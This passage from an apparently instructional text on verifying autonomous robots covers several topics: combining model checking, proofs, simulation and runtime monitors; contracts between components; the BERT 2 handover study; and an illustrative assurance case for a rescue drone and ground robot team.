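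For the other changes, Gordon developed checks that examine only the affected part of the model. In tests with three agents of 45 states each, re-checking a "never" property after one change took less than 0.002 seconds, while a full check took 0.4 seconds. A special test for one type of widened condition was about half a billion times faster than the full check. The test missed no harmful changes, but half of its predictions for these plans were false alarms.

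Retraining a neural network rarely fits these rules. Training adjusts many weights at once, and engineers can't translate the result into a list of deleted and added transitions. If the old network always chose one action in each situation, any different choice by the new network adds behaviour, so the change is not a pure deletion. To show that the new network only narrows the old behaviour, a verifier would have to compare the two on every input.

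As after a deletion, the proof still holds after retraining if it let the network propose anything, as with the language-model coordinator behind its gate, and if the gate or shield and the rest of the model stay the same. Any retrained network then produces only runs that were already checked. Engineers still have to repeat the tests that measure how well the team performs.

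## Combining the evidence and judging the case

The rescue team's engineers have a proof about the drone's battery, a model-checking result about the ground robot's plans, a miss rate for the detector and logs from the monitors. Each result comes from a different tool and concerns a different model. Before the team goes into a damaged district, someone must judge whether the results fit together and are enough.

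### Four tools on one rover

Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues verified four parts of a simulated Mars rover in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020). People on Earth make most of the real Curiosity's decisions, and each message takes between 4 and 24 minutes to arrive. The researchers added an agent, written in the BDI language Gwendolen, that decides where the simulated rover goes. The rover visits three waypoints in a repeating loop. It should skip any waypoint with high radiation and keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind.

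The software runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages.

| Part | Tool | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | AJPF, the model checker for agent programs | Whenever the agent sends the rover to a waypoint, it eventually believes that the rover is there |
| The agent's interface with its surroundings | Dafny's built-in verifier | The agent chooses no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready, and the rover is never at B while the radiation there is too high |
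| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for CSP, a notation for communicating processes | Each command starts on the right device and eventually produces a result |
| The running system | Monitors generated by ROSMonitoring | Wind and radiation readings are positive, and the system reports "fine" when both are below 5 |

The tools complemented each other. AJPF can check only agent programs, so the researchers modelled the messages in CSP. The Dafny proof assumed a particular relation between the readings and the reported conditions, and a monitor checked that assumption while the system ran.

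There was also a gap between the AJPF result about driving to A, which ends with a belief, and the CSP result, which ends with a message. To conclude that the rover reaches A, someone would also have to show that the wheels' node reports success only on arrival, and that the agent forms its belief only from that report. Cardoso and colleagues left linking the results to future work. They also assumed that the rover always had enough battery power, but the same assumption for the rescue drone would exclude one of its main dangers.

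### Contracts between the tools

Some of the same researchers proposed a way to make these links. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, give each component a contract in first-order logic, which can express statements about all objects or some object of a given kind. If one component's output is the next one's input, and the first guarantee $G_1$ implies the second assumption $A_2$, then

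$$A_1 \rightarrow \Diamond G_2.$$

In their example, a detection component finds obstacles, a planner proposes routes and an agent chooses the shortest. They verified the planner and the agent formally but only tested the detection component, because it might contain a learned part. Applying the rule twice gives the conclusion that if the detection component receives valid input, the agent eventually returns the shortest obstacle-free route. This conclusion is not fully proven, because it depends on the detection component finding every obstacle, which testing cannot guarantee.

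The researchers suggest judging confidence by how many kinds of method (testing, simulation and formal verification) engineers have applied to each component. This count is crude, because two methods can share the same wrong assumption.

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022, revised August 2026) extends the method and applies it to a simulated rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. Engineers write a contract for each important node and combine the contracts by hand, using rules for chains, branches and joins. They then verify each node with whatever method suits it. The VANDA tool turns the guarantees into monitors, which added negligible time to the rover's rounds.

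A contract also lets engineers replace one implementation with another. The researchers wrote a second version of the rover's agent in Dafny and proved that it met the same contract, although someone would still have to translate it into a working ROS node.

The contracts guide the verification of each node, but they aren't always formally connected to it. Luckcuck and colleagues say that a formal link is often difficult or impossible. Without one, the property that is verified can be weaker than the contract. In one of their own translations, the contract requires the agent to inspect each waypoint, but the agent's "inspect" action doesn't include the waypoint's number, so an agent that skipped waypoint 4 could satisfy the translated property by inspecting waypoint 5. The researchers noticed this and added a property about which waypoints the agent believes it has inspected.

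In another mismatch, the published requirements require the rover to abandon its mission if radiation is high ("red"), but the contract and the program also send it back when radiation is medium ("orange"). An agent can therefore meet the contract and still skip waypoints it is required to inspect.

The rules can also show only that something happens eventually. They showed that another rover recharges fully when required, but not that its battery never runs out. An earlier study had verified that second property with a different tool. The rescue drone needs the second property, so its contracts must include deadlines.

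The researchers examined 56 papers on verifying autonomous systems to see how widely the method might apply. They judged it suitable for the systems in 20 papers and unsuitable for those in another 20, which involved swarms or distributed systems with an unspecified number of members. Nine papers on teams of fixed size were borderline. The method might extend to such teams by treating each member as a component, but its rules don't allow contracts that depend on each other in a circle, as those in the original pad design did.

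### A common mathematical meaning

A more ambitious approach is to define every notation in one mathematical theory, so engineers can prove that a result in one notation implies an assumption in another. The British consortium described by Mousavi and colleagues uses Unifying Theories of Programming, which represents different kinds of program and model as logical statements about what an observer could record. By 2022 the consortium had formalised the meanings of several kinds of model in Isabelle/UTP, a proof assistant, and was still formalising its newer notations.

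This work lets engineers check some translations they would otherwise have to trust. It cannot show that a model resembles the robot, and a translation may not be available when engineers change tools to make a proof feasible. Luckcuck and colleagues recount an earlier rover study in which a model checker couldn't verify the planner on grids larger than four by four. The researchers switched to a proof that covered grids of any size, but it used a more abstract, and therefore less accurate, model of the planner.

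For a small team, contracts are the more practical choice today. Engineers can write them without first formalising every notation, as long as a second person checks each translation.

### When proof, simulation and experiment disagree

Engineers can also verify the same requirement in several ways and investigate any differences between the results. Webster, Western and colleagues did this in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) for BERT 2, a robot that hands a table leg to a person. The robot should let go only when its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers set a target of 95 percent successful handovers for a factory and 60 percent for a laboratory.

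| Evidence, in order | Success rate | What it revealed, or what had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model | Almost 100% | Used guessed sensor accuracies and left out dropped objects |
| 100 simulations | 80% | The robot often dropped the leg |
| 100 handovers to ten volunteers | 88% | Two drops, seven undetected pulls and three location errors |
| 500 simulations | 87.8% | The researchers had made the physics more realistic and added gentler pulls and location errors |
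| Revised probabilistic model | 88.0% | The researchers had corrected the sensor model and added drops and software crashes |

The researchers needed several attempts to correct the probabilistic model. When they entered the measured sensor error rates, the predicted success rate stayed near 100 percent. The modelled robot kept taking new readings until all three sensors agreed or its time ran out, so a single error had little effect. But the error rates had been measured per handover, not per reading. Allowing each sensor only one result per handover lowered the prediction to 90.0 percent. Adding dropped objects lowered it to 88.2 percent, and adding a rare software crash to 88.0 percent.

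We can reproduce the final figure by multiplying the chances of avoiding each of the four failures:

$$0.929 \times 0.969 \times 0.98 \times 0.998 \approx 0.880.$$

The first three factors come from the volunteers' handovers, so the model was almost certain to agree with that experiment. The researchers also tuned the simulator to the same data. The agreement shows that the models can reproduce the experiment, but it isn't independent confirmation. Webster and colleagues report an average of 87.9 percent, plus or minus 0.1, whereas 100 independent handovers with 88 successes give a 95 percent confidence interval from about 80 to 94 percent. Even this wider range is enough to conclude that the robot misses the factory target and meets the laboratory one. The researchers could test the models more rigorously by predicting the success rate in new conditions before measuring it.

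The disagreements were more informative. Simulation showed that the robot could drop the leg, but a separate hardware test then showed that the simulator overstated how often this happened. The robot dropped the leg in 20 percent of simulations but in only three of 100 real attempts. The 500 later simulations exposed a crash in the control software that the experiments had missed. Fisher (2021), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, warns that every probabilistic model of a real environment is wrong and that nobody knows by how much. The first model, which predicted almost no failures, is an example.

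Results can also differ because the same requirement is interpreted in different ways. One requirement was that the robot shall hand over the object if the human is ready. It held in all 446 simulations that tested it, but in only 88 of 98 real handovers. The simulator's monitor relied on the sensors to determine whether the person was ready, so a sensor error could never count as a violation. The researchers identified this difference but did not repeat the comparison with a corrected monitor.

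The methods also filled gaps in each other's coverage. The volunteers were always ready, so the experiments never tested whether the robot holds on to the leg when a person isn't ready, which simulation tested 53 times. The simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot, so only the experiments tested its speed limit at close range.

### Joining a proof to a test result

Engineers can combine a proof with test results when the tests measure how often the proof's assumptions fail. Suppose we have proved that the drone lands safely if the wind wastes at most one step and its warning reaches the ground robot in time. The drone can then fail only if at least one of these assumptions fails, so

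$$P(\text{failure}) \leq P(\text{too much wind}) + P(\text{late warning}).$$

In 1,000 independent wind recordings, the wind never wastes more than one step, and in 600 independent radio trials, every warning arrives in time (all numbers for the rescue team are illustrative). With 95 percent confidence in each bound, the probability that the wind wastes more than one step is at most about 0.3 percent, and the probability that a warning arrives too late is at most about 0.5 percent. Adding these bounds gives a combined probability of at most 0.8 percent, or one failure in 125 returns, even if the two events are related. Confidence in the combined bound is at least 90 percent, because each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

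If the rescue service wants fewer than one failure in 1,000 returns, the engineers could allow half of that failure rate for each assumption. They would then need about 6,000 trials of each without a failure. They still have to test, but the proof lets them test the wind and the radio separately instead of flying thousands of complete missions. However, the sum includes only the assumptions that somebody has written down.

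### An assurance case for the rescue team

Engineers often draw an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to arguments and evidence. Webster and colleagues cite advice to argue separately that a system is safe and that the evidence for its safety is trustworthy. The last column of the table below lists the questions that engineers must answer in the second argument.

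The top claim is that the repaired team is acceptable for daylight searches of six sectors in gusts below 12 metres per second. It rests on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone lands before its battery is empty | Its battery always covers the distance home and any wasted step | A proof and a model check | The wind wastes at most one step; the pad is free on arrival | A cold or old battery may drain faster |
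| The pad is free when the drone arrives | The ground robot leaves within two steps of receiving a warning | A check of the robot's plans; 600 radio trials | The warning arrives within one step | The radio trials took place in an open field, away from rubble |
| The drone reports at least 99 percent of the people it photographs | The detector finds them, and a program sends their positions | 300 test pictures without a miss; tests of the program | Mission pictures resemble the test pictures | Few test pictures show people who are half buried |
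| The team photographs all six sectors within 31 minutes | The time limits add up to 30.5 minutes, including a 30-second wait for the pad | Timed field runs | One charging stop is enough | A second stop would add five minutes |

The doubt about the battery is serious because the drone's worst return takes four steps and uses all four of its remaining units. If each step used 1.1 units, the drone would need 4.4 and would fall before landing. The engineers should measure the battery's consumption in the cold and increase the reserve before they submit the case.

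The fourth claim allows the team 31 minutes, so someone at the rescue service has to accept the change from the original 30.

The argument connecting the four claims to the top one is also in doubt, because the list may be incomplete. Fisher points out that certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify in advance and that won't change during the system's life. This assumption can easily fail in a disaster area. For example, an injured person might sit down on the landing pad, but the pad's contracts cover only the drone and the ground robot.

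The engineers could add a sensor that detects anything on the pad and choose a second landing place. Fisher criticises the habit of letting a system act without restriction and relying on a monitor to flag anything bad. Here too, a monitor's alarm could come too late for the drone to land elsewhere.

### An underwater vehicle that relies on learned perception

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an assurance case for a vehicle that depends much more on a learned component. The vehicle, based on a low-cost BlueROV, follows a pipe or cable along the seabed and avoids obstacles. It has no satellite positioning, its communication is limited, and currents push it off course. Neural networks label regions of each sonar image to show where things are.

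The engineers used bowtie diagrams to analyse what could go wrong. A bowtie puts a dangerous event in the middle, with its possible causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and marks the barriers that should stop each path. For this vehicle, the event might be losing track of the pipe. A current or a mislabelled sonar image could cause it, and a collision could follow. The engineers then used Goal Structuring Notation to connect their safety claims to evidence.

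The researchers gathered evidence at several levels. They verified the networks that label the sonar images, analysed parts of the closed loop in which the vehicle acts on those labels, and used simulation to validate their models. During a mission, online reachability analysis recalculates where the vehicle could go to account for uncertainty about its surroundings. Other parts of the work dealt with faults and battery management.

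This pattern suits a learned component better than a single accuracy figure does, because it traces an error from the image to the vehicle's movement. The rescue team's third claim needs the same treatment. A missed person affects where the ground robot goes, so the case should also state whether the drone photographs the sector again and who can send the robot there without a detection.

The workshop report still lists uncertainty about the environment and limited observation as open problems for the vehicle. Verifying a network's response to a sonar image doesn't show that the image contains enough information to detect the pipe.

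### What standards cover

Standards provide some of the claims that an assurance case must support. Webster and colleagues based several requirements on three ISO standards from 2011 to 2016, which cover industrial, personal-care and collaborative robots. One requirement limits the speed of the robot's hand to 250 millimetres per second when it is within 10 centimetres of a person. Engineers can test this requirement whether the controller is learned or hand-written, but it concerns one robot and one person.

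The workshop report describes a similar focus in a simulated warehouse with a floor robot, a gantry robot and four automated vehicles. The engineers derived a safety property from standards for collaborative robots and monitored it during operation. The property concerned the distance between the gantry robot and a human operator, so monitoring it couldn't detect two vehicles blocking each other.

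Other standards cover particular qualities or types of machine. Mousavi and colleagues list UL 4600 for the safety of autonomous vehicles, and two IEEE projects on transparency and fail-safe design. IEEE's draft guide to verification can help engineers choose their evidence, but following it doesn't oblige a regulator to approve the result.

The nuclear industry makes limited use of AI because developers struggle to show that it is safe. The workshop report describes a design for an inspection robot whose safety system is physically separate from its control system and independent of it. The rescue team could likewise give the drone a simple battery circuit that triggers its return whatever the neural detector is doing.

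None of this establishes which miss rate or robustness proof a regulator would accept for the detector, or what evidence it would require about the shared pad. The rescue service should ask its regulator both questions and check which editions of the standards are in force. Separate approvals for the drone and the ground robot would not determine what evidence the regulator requires about the pad.

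### Questions for the reviewer

The reviewer should look for assumptions that nobody is responsible for. In the case above, the ground robot is responsible for clearing the pad, and an operator with a wind meter can cancel a flight in strong gusts, but nobody is assigned to check the battery's consumption in the cold or keep people off the pad. The reviewer should also check that monitors cover assumptions about the environment. VANDA's monitors check only guarantees, so they may show that a component has failed without showing that the environment caused it.

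**Which models has anyone compared with the real system?** The Curiosity and nuclear-store studies ran entirely in simulation, so they include no such comparison. The handover study does, and its most useful figures come from before the researchers tuned their models. A reviewer should ask for the original predictions as well as the final ones. For the rescue team, the comparison should cover the battery model, the wind limit, the radio delay and the simulator's pictures.

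Engineers should record the versions of the software, hardware and model used for every result, so that reviewers can tell which results predate the last change. Suppose the engineers tested the detector in April and retrained it in May. The April test no longer supports the claim about missed people, even if the new detector is probably better. If they then updated the ground robot in June, they must check again how quickly it leaves the pad. Until they do, the claim that the drone lands safely lacks part of its support, even though the drone hasn't changed.
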